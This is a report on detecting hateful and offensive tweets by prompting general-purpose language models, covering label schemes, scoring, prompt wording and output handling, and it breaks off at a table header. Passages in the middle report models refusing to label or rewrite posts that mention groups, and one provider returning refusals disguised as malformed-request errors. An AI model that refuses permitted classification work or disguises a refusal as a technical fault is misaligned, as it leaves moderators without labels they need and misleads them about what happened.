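# Detecting hateful and offensive tweets by prompting a general-purpose language model

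## The task, the labels and the scores

Hate speech detection is the task of deciding, from the text of a post, whether it attacks people for belonging to some group. Broader versions also include posts that are merely insulting or vulgar. Posts on Twitter, now X, are short and numerous. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022. No staff could read that many, so platforms use software to pick out tweets, then act on them directly or pass them to human reviewers. The software is a classifier, which assigns each tweet one of a few fixed labels.

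For a long time, building a good detector of hateful tweets meant gathering thousands of tweets, paying people to label them, and adjusting a model until its answers matched the labels. General-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, offer a shortcut. They are trained to continue text and follow instructions rather than to do a single task such as hate detection. A user can ask one in plain words whether a tweet is hateful. The text the user sends, including the instruction, the tweet and any examples, is called the prompt.

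### Prompting and training

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the tweet, but no labelled examples. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of Urdu comments in Latin script, told the model that it was a hate speech detection assistant, described a toxic and a non-toxic class in one line each, and required a reply of only 1 or 0.

Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples to the prompt before the tweet. Bauer, Preisig and Volk (2024), in *Offensiveness, Hate, Emotion and GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twelve examples, picked at random from a training set with the same number for each label, and presented them as earlier turns of the chat. The examples affect only the answer to that prompt and do not change the model's weights, the numbers inside it that are set during training.

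A trained classifier is a model whose weights have been adjusted using labelled tweets, usually thousands of them. It often starts as a fairly small model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from unlabelled text. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tuned BERTweet, a relative of BERT trained on English tweets, on about 530,000 labelled items using one graphics card. A classifier like this takes little compute to run, but it applies the definition of hate in its training labels, so changing the definition requires new labels and more training.

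Deroy and Maity (2024), in *HateGPT*, give the usual reasons for prompting instead. It requires no data preparation or training, and when a new form of abuse appears, the user can rewrite the prompt the same day. They entered GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot, in the HASOC 2024 contest. Satapara (2024), in *[CFP] HASOC 2024*, the call for participants, had announced that the English task would come with test tweets only, so teams that wanted to train a classifier had to borrow labels from elsewhere, mostly from earlier contests. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, adds the example of harassment in small online communities, where labelled data is scarce.

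Borrowed labels also become outdated. Bauer and colleagues point to a hate benchmark on which a trained model scored almost 0.8 out of 1 on tweets held back from the training collection, while no trained model on the public leaderboard scored above 0.56 on the test tweets. Much of the training data came from an earlier collection than the test set, which they think is the likely reason.

Where good labels exist, training a model on them tends to be more accurate than prompting. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hate speech tasks, and the trained model clearly beat the same base model prompted zero-shot with the same instructions. Prompting still requires some labelled tweets to check how often the answers are right.

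The method is only a few years old. Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021), in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, found that GPT-3 did little better than chance on racist and sexist comments until the prompt included several examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo came into use for this task in 2023, and GPT-4 soon after. Tonneau and colleagues have since tested GPT-5.1, which found most hateful tweets only by also flagging far more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.6 Terra as its substitute, and by November OpenAI no longer listed GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models awaiting retirement. GPT-5.1 is due to shut down in April 2027. The published results for GPT-3.5 Turbo still show a good deal about how a prompted classifier behaves, but outsiders can no longer rerun the experiments.

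### Three definitions of the thing to detect

HASOC (Hate Speech and Offensive Content Identification) is a shared task, a contest in which every team labels the same tweets and the organisers score those labels against labels made by people. The 2024 English task had two labels, HOF and NOT. *Overview of the HASOC Track at FIRE 2024*, by Raihan, Ghosh and colleagues, defines HOF as the label for a post with hateful, offensive or profane content, and NOT as the label for a post with none of the three.

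*Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2021) divides HOF into hate, offence and profanity. Hate means ascribing bad qualities to people because they are members of a group, offence means insulting or degrading an individual, and profanity means unacceptable language without any insult. The English training set had 2,501 HOF tweets, of which 683 were hate and 1,196 were profane. A model that flagged all the hateful tweets and nothing else would have missed nearly three quarters of HOF.

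The boundary between HOF and NOT is still rough. Among the sample tweets in the 2024 overview, one that uses the f-word to tell office staff to go home is labelled HOF, while "Damn that was quick" is labelled NOT, although the 2021 definitions gave "damn" as an example of cursing.

*SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) describes another shared task, with a much narrower hateful label. The paper defines hate speech broadly, covering race, religion, sexual orientation and more, but annotators marked a tweet as hateful only if it targeted women or immigrants. Swearing does not by itself make a tweet hateful. One sample tweet labelled non-hateful calls some unnamed people brainless, heartless and worse, and hopes that karma will catch up with them. The organisers deliberately raised the share of hateful tweets, from about 10% of those annotated to 42% of the English test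 set.

Platforms also write their own rules. X forbids attacks on people based on race, caste, religion, age, ethnic or national origin, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or serious disease. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has a similar list but is much more detailed. It generally covers attacks on people but not on concepts or institutions, and it covers swearing at a protected group. It makes exceptions for quoting a slur to condemn it, for satire, and for some cursing at a gender after a romantic break-up. It protects immigrants, as such, only from the most severe attacks, so a sneer at immigrants that counts as hateful in the SemEval data could well be allowed on Facebook.

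The invented tweet "Train cancelled again and it's fucking freezing out here" insults nobody. It is HOF under HASOC because it is profane, but it contains nothing to flag under the other two schemes. The table applies the three definitions to this tweet and to four others, which are described rather than quoted.

| Tweet | HASOC 2024 | SemEval-2019 Task 5 | X's rule on hateful conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
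| The cancelled train | HOF | not hateful | allowed |
| Calls one person an idiot for a comment | HOF | not hateful | allowed |
| States that all poor people are stupid | HOF | not hateful | allowed |
| Calls all members of a religion criminals | HOF | not hateful | forbidden |
| Calls women, as a group, stupid | HOF | hateful | forbidden |

Poverty is not on X's list, so the statement in the third row is allowed, though Mandl and colleagues use it as their example of hate. "Allowed" here refers only to the hateful conduct rule. Repeated insults to one person might still break X's separate rule on harassment.

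The labeling schemes in the table disagree because they serve different purposes, and a classifier can only be right or wrong relative to one of them. This matters more for prompting than for training. A trained classifier learns the scheme from its labels even if nobody writes it down, whereas a prompted model has only the instruction, the examples and the notion of "hateful" it learned in its own training.

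### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its answers with the labels people have already given the same tweets. Suppose people have labelled 100 tweets under the HASOC scheme, 40 as HOF and 60 as NOT, and the classifier answers as follows.

| | Human label HOF | Human label NOT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers HOF | 30 true positives | 15 false positives | 45 |
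| Classifier answers NOT | 10 false negatives | 45 true negatives | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, here 75 in 100. It doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, and the difference is important for moderation. A false positive is a harmless tweet flagged as abusive, which somebody may take down, while a false negative is an abusive tweet that the classifier misses, so it stays up.

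Precision is the share of flagged tweets that human labelers also put in the class, here 30 of 45, or 0.667. Recall is the share of tweets in the class that the classifier flagged, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. It is easy to raise one while lowering the other. A classifier that flags every tweet has perfect recall, and one that flags only the most blatant tweet probably has perfect precision.

F1 combines the two:

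F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If 40 of 100 tweets belong to the target class, flagging all 100 gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.40. The ordinary average of those is 0.70, but F1 is 0.571.

F1 belongs to one class at a time. The same sums for NOT, treating NOT as the class to be found, run like this:

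| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOF | 30/45 = 0.667 | 30/40 = 0.750 | 0.706 |
| NOT | 45/55 = 0.818 | 45/60 = 0.750 | 0.783 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, here 0.744. It gives each class the same weight, however many tweets the class holds, which is why Basile and colleagues ranked their contestants by it. A classifier that always answers NOT would be right on 60 of the 100 tweets but have a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because its F1 is 0.75 for NOT and 0 for HOF.

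Classifiers with nearly the same macro-F1 can make different errors. Suppose a second classifier catches 36 of the 40 HOF tweets, where the first caught 30, but wrongly flags 22 harmless tweets, where the first flagged 15. Its macro-F1 is 0.740, almost the same as the first's. Whether it is an improvement depends on what happens to a flagged tweet, which F1 scores don't measure.

The scores also depend on the scheme behind the human labels. Bauer and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 zero-shot on the SemEval test set with a simple prompt that did not mention women or immigrants. The model's precision was 0.45, meaning that only 45% of the tweets it flagged as hateful had that label in the data. Flagging every tweet would have given 0.42. They attribute the low precision to the mismatch between hate in general and hate against those two groups. This is probably part of the explanation, but hate against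 other groups is unlikely to account for all the false alarms, because the organisers gathered many of the tweets with keywords chosen for those two targets. Ordinary abuse that contains one of the keywords, like the karma tweet, may account for a fair part of them. In either case, a low score like this reflects the definition missing from the prompt at least as much as the model's grasp of English.

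The human labels are uncertain. Two annotators will agree on some tweets by chance, so researchers often report a measure that corrects for this, such as Cohen's kappa for two annotators or Krippendorff's alpha for any number. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mandl and colleagues report 69% agreement on whether English tweets were HOF or NOT. About 65% of their training tweets were HOF, so two people guessing in those proportions would have agreed on roughly 55% of tweets, which gives a kappa of only about 0.3.

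## From a tweet to a label, step by step

Deroy and Maity entered HASOC 2024 as team TextTitans, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and a two-sentence prompt. Their entry is a good one to follow from end to end because it is about as simple as a prompted classifier can be. The example input is an invented tweet, "Train cancelled again and it's fucking freezing out here", which is HOF only because of the swear word.

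### Building the prompt

A program inserts the tweet into a fixed prompt. The first sentence of the prompt is "Please Check whether the Tweet-<Tweet> is Hate and Offensive or Non Hate-Offensive", with the tweet in place of "<Tweet>". In the second sentence, Deroy and Maity tell the model to state only one of those two phrases.

Only a hyphen and the word "is" separate the tweet from the instruction around it. This probably does no harm for a one-line tweet, but when a tweet has several sentences, the model has to infer where it ends. Many later systems keep the instruction and the text apart. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), a study of models that flag too much, shows a request to GPT-5 with the instruction in a system message, which holds standing instructions, and the comment in a separate user message. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking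 Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, divide their prompts the same way, partly to save money, since the provider can store the repeated instruction and reuse it for every item.

The HASOC prompt also defines neither label. It does not mention profanity, and "Hate and Offensive", taken literally, covers only tweets that are both. "Non Hate-Offensive" would therefore be a reasonable label for the train tweet under the prompt's wording, but the organisers would mark it wrong.

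### From tokens to scores

Software next splits the prompt into tokens, the chunks of text that a language model works with. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word, a misspelling or a hashtag tends to break into several. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 100,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. It looks up the vector for every token in the prompt and adds information about the token's position so that the order of the words isn't lost.

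For the steps that follow, Deroy and Maity give the standard formulas of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI has not published the internals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the formulas describe the general design and may differ in detail from this model. The central one is attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three transformations of the token vectors. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a number for how much the second matters to the first. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps these numbers from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to 1. The token's new vector is the weighted average of the values. In GPT models, this average can include only the values of the token itself and the tokens before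 it. So the vector for "freezing" can include information from the swear word before it, and the vector at the end of the prompt can include information from the whole tweet and both label phrases.

A second step then transforms each vector by itself:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here the W and b terms are weights from training. The model repeats the two steps through many layers. At the end it turns the vector in the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, also known as a logit, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

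P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum is over the vocabulary. Suppose that "Hate" and "Non" are single tokens, that "Hate", "Non" and "The" have the scores below after the train tweet, and that all other tokens score too low to matter.

| Possible next token | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 4 | 54.6 | 0.705 |
| Non | 3 | 20.1 | 0.260 |
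| The | 1 | 2.7 | 0.035 |

The software draws one token at random using these probabilities. Deroy and Maity write that the model selects the most likely token, but they ran it at temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9, at which a less likely token is sometimes drawn. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, until the model produces a marker for the end of its reply. After "Hate", the model almost always continues with "and Offensive" because the phrase appears twice in the prompt, so in practice the first token determines the label.

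A short piece of code then turns "Hate and Offensive" into HOF and "Non Hate-Offensive" into NOT, and the file is ready to submit.

### A label is only likely text

A trained classifier such as BERT ends in a layer with one score per class, so with two classes it always outputs one of the two. GPT-3.5 Turbo ends in about 100,000 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, and can reply with any text. Likely replies to this prompt include "Hate and Offensive", but also "The tweet is offensive" and "It depends on the context". *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) notes that listing the permitted labels in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will output one of them, and that small models are especially likely to stray.

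The code that converts replies to labels can introduce errors. A program that looks for the words "hate and offensive" anywhere in a reply would label "Not hate and offensive" as HOF. Deroy and Maity do not report how they matched replies to labels, or how many replies matched neither phrase.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether each of 3,481 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube was hateful, offensive or toxic. When they used the same loosely worded question they had given human annotators, with "Yes" and "No" as options, the model often gave neither answer. On "offensive" they classed 850 answers, nearly a quarter, as uncertain. One reply, to a comment that called for people to be run out of the country, began with a disclaimer that a language model cannot perceive feelings, then explained that some people might find the comment offensive.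 A human reader could take this as a weak yes, but the program needs a rule for labelling it.

Almost all of these answers disappeared with a stricter prompt that allowed only yes or no. The table gives the number of comments without a usable answer, calculated from the totals that Li and colleagues report for each class.

| Question | Loosely worded question | Yes or no only |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hateful? | 201 | 0 |
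| Is it offensive? | 850 | 3 |
| Is it toxic? | 149 | 5 |

In the few remaining failures, the model mistook one comment for several and gave several answers. The same thing happened with 11 comments when Li and colleagues asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, and they removed those comments from that analysis. There is no obvious way to turn several answers into one label afterwards. A program that keeps the first answer will miss the insult in a tweet that opens politely and ends with one, while a program that flags a tweet whenever any answer is yes will lean towards HOF.

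A general-purpose model may refuse to label a hateful tweet, because developers train these models to turn down harmful requests and a request that contains such a tweet can look like one. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite hateful or toxic posts in cleaner language. On HateXplain, a collection of posts with many words for ethnic, religious and other groups, GPT-3.5 refused 19.4% of the time and the open model Mixtral 32.5%. On another collection, ParaDetox, no model refused more than about a fifth of the time. Rewriting a post is more demanding than labelling it, so these figures probably overstate the problem for classification. The rates on HateXplain are probably high because words for groups make a post seem more harmful to the model than it is. This matters for classification because posts that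 mention groups are the ones that a hate classifier most needs to sort.

The form of a refusal also varies by provider. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a study that asked models to repeat passages of text, found that DeepSeek often refused by returning an error code that normally means a malformed request, even though the requests were valid. At other times it apologised in ordinary English. Code that treats the error as a technical fault will log these refusals as failed connections.

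### What to do with the remainder

Researchers usually drop the unusable answers, which can overstate the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.77 on "offensive" for the loosely worded question, but only over the 2,631 comments for which the model gave a clear answer. If every uncertain answer counted as a mistake, accuracy over all 3,481 comments would be about 0.58.

When a study compares several models, the tweets lost to unusable replies add up. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) ran eight models with downloadable weights on 11,315 tweets. They divided unusable replies into indeterminate ones, which gave a label such as "Potentially" or "Ambiguous" where the prompt required yes or no, and failures, in which the model refused or ran past the length limit. Across five prompts, the 12-billion-parameter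 version of Google's Gemma gave an unusable reply for 15.34% of posts, and three other models did so for between 3.5% and 5%. To compare all the models on the same tweets, Patel and colleagues dropped every tweet that had received an unusable reply from any model, which left 8,555. This removed similar shares of the antisemitic tweets (22%) and the others (25%).

When the model refuses to label a tweet, a moderation system must still decide whether to leave the tweet up. Counting a refusal as HOF makes sense if the model refuses mainly the worst tweets, but if it refuses tweets because they mention a group, this rule will also flag harmless tweets by and about minorities. Sending refused tweets to a human reviewer is safer, provided there are few of them. A contest like HASOC needs a label for every tweet, so the entrant has to guess or ask the model again.

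### Making the model choose

The simplest remedy is to ask for only the label, as Deroy and Maity did in their second sentence. Researchers still do this with much newer models; *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* asks GPT-5 to simply answer yes or no. This does not remove the uncertainty behind a hedged reply, though. The model still has to choose an answer, and Li and colleagues noticed that with the strict prompt it tended to answer no.

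A strict output format may also lower accuracy. Patel and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did worse under formatting constraints, so they let their models write freely first and put the label at the end. With this approach, one model, QwQ 32B, ran past the limit of 2,048 tokens, mostly when the prompt included a long definition of antisemitism with examples. A prompt that took the models through a series of questions about the tweet, such as whether it was sarcastic or quoting someone else, reduced refusals by the smallest Llama model to 0.07%. Many later models can combine the two approaches by reasoning first and applying the format only to the final answer.

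Bauer and colleagues used OpenAI's logit_bias setting to restrict the model to their labels, instead of relying on the prompt's wording. The setting adds a number to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax step. They gave their label tokens a bonus so large that the model could in effect produce nothing else. With a bonus of 100 in the example above, "Hate" goes from 4 to 104 and "Non" from 3 to 103, while "The" stays at 1. The probabilities become 0.731 for "Hate", 0.269 for "Non" and practically zero for everything else. The gap between the two labels is still one point, so the odds between them do not change, and the probability that had gone to other tokens is split between them in those same proportions. Labels that consist of several tokens are harder to handle, because the user has to steer each step.

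With this method, the wording of the prompt affects the scores of the two labels, and therefore which one is chosen. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the exact wording is not relevant, but that holds only for the form of the answer. Forcing a label also hides the cases where the model would have refused or hedged, which may be the ones a moderator most wants to see.

Another way is to ignore the text of the reply and compare the probabilities of the labels directly. OpenAI's interface does not return the full list of probabilities, as Bauer and colleagues point out, but it can return those of the most likely tokens. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how models label moral values in text, used the top 20. The method takes the probability of the chosen label, looks for the opposite label among the 20, and rescales the two to add up to 1. If the opposite label is absent, the chosen one gets a probability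 of 1. In the train example, 0.705 and 0.260 become 0.731 and 0.269, the same as with the bonus.

Token probabilities give each tweet a score as well as a label, so a platform that wants fewer false alarms can flag only tweets that score above, say, 0.9. But the score is not necessarily the chance that the tweet is hateful. Scores are calibrated if about 73 in 100 tweets with a score of 0.73 really belong to the class, and *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* warns that softmax does not guarantee this. The highest-scoring label may also differ from the one the model would have written. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two methods on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One of Google's Gemma models got 30.2% of questions right when judged by its most likely first token and 50.8% when judged by its written answer, though the two results were nearly equal for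 a Mistral model. *My Answer is C* (2024) finds that the mismatch is worst on topics where the model is likely to refuse, which is a concern when labeling hate speech. Both studies used models that are now old, so the gap may not be as large in current ones. Running a few hundred tweets both ways would show how often the two methods disagree.

### Fixed formats and retries

Current interfaces can guarantee the form of the answer. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes a feature in which the developer supplies a schema that specifies the fields a reply must have and the values each may take. For HASOC, the schema could have a single field that allows only "HOF" or "NOT". The reply comes as JSON, a text format that programs can read reliably. Such systems usually block every token that would break the schema at each step, a more flexible version of Bauer and colleagues' trick.

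GPT-3.5 Turbo never had this feature. OpenAI offers it from GPT-4o onwards, while older models have at most a weaker mode that ensures valid JSON but not the right values. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to shut down along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o is due to shut down in January 2027. Anyone building such a classifier on OpenAI's models today can expect a fixed format as standard.

A reply can still hit the length limit and break off, and the model can still refuse. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to Structured Outputs*, a refusal arrives in a separate field, so a program can count refusals without searching for apologies. Where an interface lacks such a field, a second model can identify refusals. In an experiment described in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models edited posts, some of them hateful, and the open model Llama 3.1 judged whether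 each reply was a refusal. The researchers asked Llama twice about each reply and discarded the reply if either answer was yes.

A schema can also permit a third value, such as "unsure". The hedged replies that Li and colleagues had to sort by hand would then come back as a separate category, ready for human review. Whether the model would use this value for the right tweets needs testing.

As a last resort, a program can repeat the request. Tichý and colleagues built retries into a tool that they used to run 48 models, most of them from 2026, on nine linguistic labelling tasks. The tool requires the model to copy back each item it labels, and repeats the request if the reply is malformed or the copy is wrong. Checking the copy would probably catch many of the comments that GPT-3.5 Turbo split into several, but it cannot show that a label is right.

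Tichý and colleagues found that current models rarely made formatting errors at ordinary temperature settings. Errors rose at very high temperatures, mostly because the models no longer produced valid JSON. When asked for modern spellings of old English words, the open model gpt-oss-120b put comments such as "no_change" in the field meant for the spelling. Its accuracy was 32%, on a task where most models passed 97%, although some of the right spellings were in the explanation field. Checking only for valid JSON would not have caught this error.

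In one task the tool also compared each answer with a dictionary, corrected small spelling differences by rule and sent the rest back to the model with suggestions. Over 36,998 answers, these steps turned 2,715 wrong answers into right ones and 220 right ones into wrong ones. The rule-based corrections fixed 560 answers and spoiled one, so nearly all the new errors came from the retries. Two labels need no dictionary, but it still makes sense to clean up the reply's capitals and stray punctuation before asking again, and to ask again only if it still matches neither label. At a temperature of zero the second reply will usually be the same as the first, so the retry needs a changed prompt or some randomness. If the model hedges on a tweet and then answers HOF when pressed, the second answer adds hardly any new evidence about the tweet.

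### The score

Deroy and Maity report results on 888 English tweets. Their three runs, at different temperatures, scored almost the same, and the best macro-F1 was 0.756. This placed their team, TextTitans, fifth of eight. The teams submitted 21 systems, and the organisers ranked each team once. The overview by Raihan and colleagues calls the score F1, but it gives the same figure for TextTitans, so the ranking evidently uses macro-F1.

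| Rank | Team | Score | Method, where the overview describes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FiRC-NLP | 0.813 | |
| 2 | Jing | 0.801 | BERT vectors fed into neural networks |
| 3 | wangkongqiang | 0.794 | word weights and BERT vectors, trained on outside data plus altered copies of tweets |
| 4 | TheNorthAtLTU | 0.764 | neural network trained on three earlier HASOC sets and a further set of offensive tweets |
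| 5 | TextTitans | 0.756 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot |
| 6 | Abishikta | 0.710 | |
| 7 | MUCS | 0.565 | similarity between each tweet and the task description |
| 8 | KK_IIITR_Research_Lab | 0.549 | several kinds of trained model on outside data |

A prompt with two sentences of instruction scored within 0.008 of a network trained on four collections of labelled posts. A gap that small means little on 888 tweets. If accuracy is around 0.76, chance in the choice of tweets alone gives a margin of about 0.03 either way, and the margin for macro-F1 is likely to be similar. The 0.057 gap to the winner is harder to attribute to chance. The seventh team also used no labelled tweets. It converted the tweets and the organisers' task description into vectors with BERT and a related model, and measured how close they were. That method scored only 0.565, so prompting a model with instructions worked much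 better than measuring how similar tweets were to the task description.

For the English test set, Raihan and colleagues report 1,776 items, exactly twice the 888 that Deroy and Maity describe. Neither paper explains the difference, so the score used for the ranking may be based on only half of the items.

Deroy and Maity also write, incorrectly, that no earlier work had explored GPT-3.5 Turbo for hate speech detection. Li and colleagues had done so in 2023. Bauer and colleagues tested the model on hateful tweets between October and December 2023 and published in May 2024, before the HASOC meeting that December. Patel and colleagues mention a third group, which had trained a version of GPT-3.5 to detect antisemitism and published in 2024.

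The paper's omissions are more serious for a reader who wants to use the method. It has no confusion matrix, the table of true and false positives and negatives, so readers cannot tell whether the model mostly missed abusive tweets or mostly flagged harmless ones. It also has no error analysis, so it is unclear how the model handled tweets that merely swear, like the one about the train, which the HASOC labels and the prompt treat differently. Deroy and Maity do not specify which release of GPT-3.5 Turbo they used, although OpenAI issued several. They did not try giving the model labelled examples, and all three runs used the same two-sentence prompt.

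## The wording of the instruction

Deroy and Maity's two-sentence prompt names the labels and specifies the answer format. An instruction can also define the labels and ask for a reason. For the HASOC labels, an instruction with all four parts might read: "Label the tweet HOF or NOT. HOF means that the tweet attacks a group, insults a person or contains profanity, even if the profanity targets nobody. Write the label on the first line and a one-sentence reason on the second." All four parts, including the answer format and the request for a reason, affect which tweets the model flags.

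### The form of the answer

The study by Li and colleagues, which supplied the counts of unusable answers above, is also the fullest test of output form on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its 3,481 comments were mostly about political news. Abuse is rare in such comments, so the team that collected them used an existing classifier to find more of it. Five crowdworkers judged whether each comment was hateful, whether it was offensive and whether it was toxic. By majority vote, 404 comments were hateful, 862 were offensive, about 800 were toxic, and 2,381 were none of the three.

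The model received the same definitions as the crowdworkers. A hateful comment expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean its members. An offensive one "contains hurtful, derogatory, or obscene comments", and a toxic one is rude enough to make readers want to leave the discussion. Li and colleagues put these definitions into five prompts. The comparisons here use the results at a temperature of zero. One prompt repeated the crowdworkers' question. Two asked for only an answer, one as yes or no and the other as a number from 0 to 1. The last two asked for the same kinds of answer followed by an explanation.

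The table compares the crowdworkers' question with the strict yes or no.

| Label | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | crowdworkers' question | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Hateful | strict yes or no | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Offensive | crowdworkers' question | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Offensive | strict yes or no | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
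| Toxic | crowdworkers' question | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Toxic | strict yes or no | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The strict prompt raised precision and lowered recall for every label, with the largest change for "hateful". Based on the scores, the model called roughly 980 comments hateful when it could answer freely and about 300 when it had to answer yes or no. It found about 290 of the truly hateful comments with the first prompt and fewer than 140 with the second. The scores for the crowdworkers' question exclude uncertain answers, but that explains almost none of the gap because only 7 of the 404 hateful comments received such answers.

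Li and colleagues rank the crowdworkers' question as the worst of the five prompts, partly because of its low accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since answering no every time would score 0.88 on "hateful", slightly better than the strict prompt. A platform that sends flagged comments to human reviewers might well prefer the looser prompt, because it misses about a quarter of the hateful comments, while the strict one misses two thirds. The reviewers would have to read about three times as many comments, though.

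### A number instead of a yes

The user can also ask the model for the probability that a comment is hateful, then choose the cut-off afterwards. The model writes this number in its reply, so it is not a token probability. One comment that swore at face masks, and more strongly at Covid, got 0.2 for hateful, 0.7 for offensive and 0.8 for toxic.

Li and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9. For "hateful" and "offensive", 0.7 matched the crowdworkers' judgments about as well as any. For "toxic", the match kept improving up to 0.9, because the model gave high toxicity scores to many comments that the crowdworkers considered acceptable. At 0.9, asking the model for a number worked better on toxicity than asking for a strict yes or no, but for "offensive" it made no clear difference. They chose the cut-offs on the same comments they used to evaluate them, so the gain would probably be a little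 smaller on new comments.

The model seldom gave a score between 0.3 and 0.7 and tended to avoid 0.5, so moving the cut-off within that range changes few labels. A comment that three of five crowdworkers called hateful did not reliably score lower than one that all five did. Li and colleagues doubt that a comment with a score of 0.6 is more likely to be hateful than one with 0.4. Such scores can be used to flag fewer tweets, but they don't rank borderline tweets well enough to decide which a moderator should read first.

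### Asking for reasons

The yes-or-no prompt with an explanation differs from the strict prompt only at the end, where it asks for yes or no on the first line and an explanation on the second. With this prompt, the model labeled 666 of 3,470 comments hateful, more than twice as many as with the strict prompt. It applied all three labels to 649 comments, while the crowdworkers did so for 263.

The request for an explanation changed the probability of "yes", as any other words in the prompt might. The explanations themselves cannot have caused the change, because the model wrote each one after the label. The change also suggests that much of the drop between the crowdworkers' question and the strict prompt came from the ban on explaining. Agreement with the crowdworkers hardly changed, with F1 rising slightly for the hateful and offensive classes and falling slightly for the others.

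Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, found a larger benefit on one of three datasets. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort 1,924 posts from HateXplain into hate speech, offensive and normal. Asking it to also list the words that led to its choice raised macro-F1 from 0.39 to 0.48. Asking it to name the group under attack raised the score to 0.50. On tweets from American extremist groups, many of them labelled as implicit hate, the gains were only 0.02 and 0.03, and on a set of toxic comments neither request made much difference.

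Wang, Hee and colleagues, in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, warn that a model's explanations may also lead users and moderators to misjudge flagged posts. Li and colleagues' data give some support for this. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered no, it usually wrote that the comment "does not" do something, while its reasons for answering yes often included hedges such as "likely" and "can be". A reviewer could easily take the unhedged wording for certainty, although the model missed many hateful comments.

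### Names for the labels

Under the strict prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged about 300 comments as hateful, 700 as offensive and nearly 1,500 as toxic, while the crowdworkers flagged 404, 862 and 801. The model therefore applied "hateful" more narrowly than people did and "toxic" much more broadly. One comment that called a news story false and added #fakenews counted as toxic on the grounds that it would discourage discussion. Li and colleagues changed the definition along with the label each time, so their results do not separate the effects of the two.

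Morbidoni and Sarra (2023), in *Can LLMs assist humans in assessing online misogyny?*, varied only the question. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,303 Reddit posts, of which experts had labelled 129 as misogynistic. They started with "Is the following post Misogynistic?" and had the model write six variations. All seven questions omitted a definition and ended with "(yes/no)".

The version that asked about contempt or prejudice towards women had a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.65. The one that asked about discriminatory attitudes towards women had a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.81. These are the only two of the seven versions that don't use the word "misogyny" or "misogynistic". The two most similar phrasings agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, while the starting question and the one about contempt agreed at only 0.74. Repeated runs of the starting question agreed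 at 0.96, even with the temperature at 1. A small change of wording can therefore change more labels than rerunning the same question does.

The effect of wording is awkward for moderators, because "contempt or prejudice" and "discriminatory attitudes" would pass for synonyms in most policy documents. But the F1 scores of all seven phrasings lie between 0.48 and 0.52. Changing the wording mostly traded precision against recall and did little to help the model tell misogynistic posts from the rest.

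### Adding a definition

Morbidoni and Sarra also expanded their starting question with a description of what counts as misogyny, adapted from the annotation scheme used to label the data. The description covered insults and derogation, as well as harmless cases such as posts that argue against misogyny. They combined it with either the soft "(yes/no)" or a strict instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No".

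| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | No clear answer |
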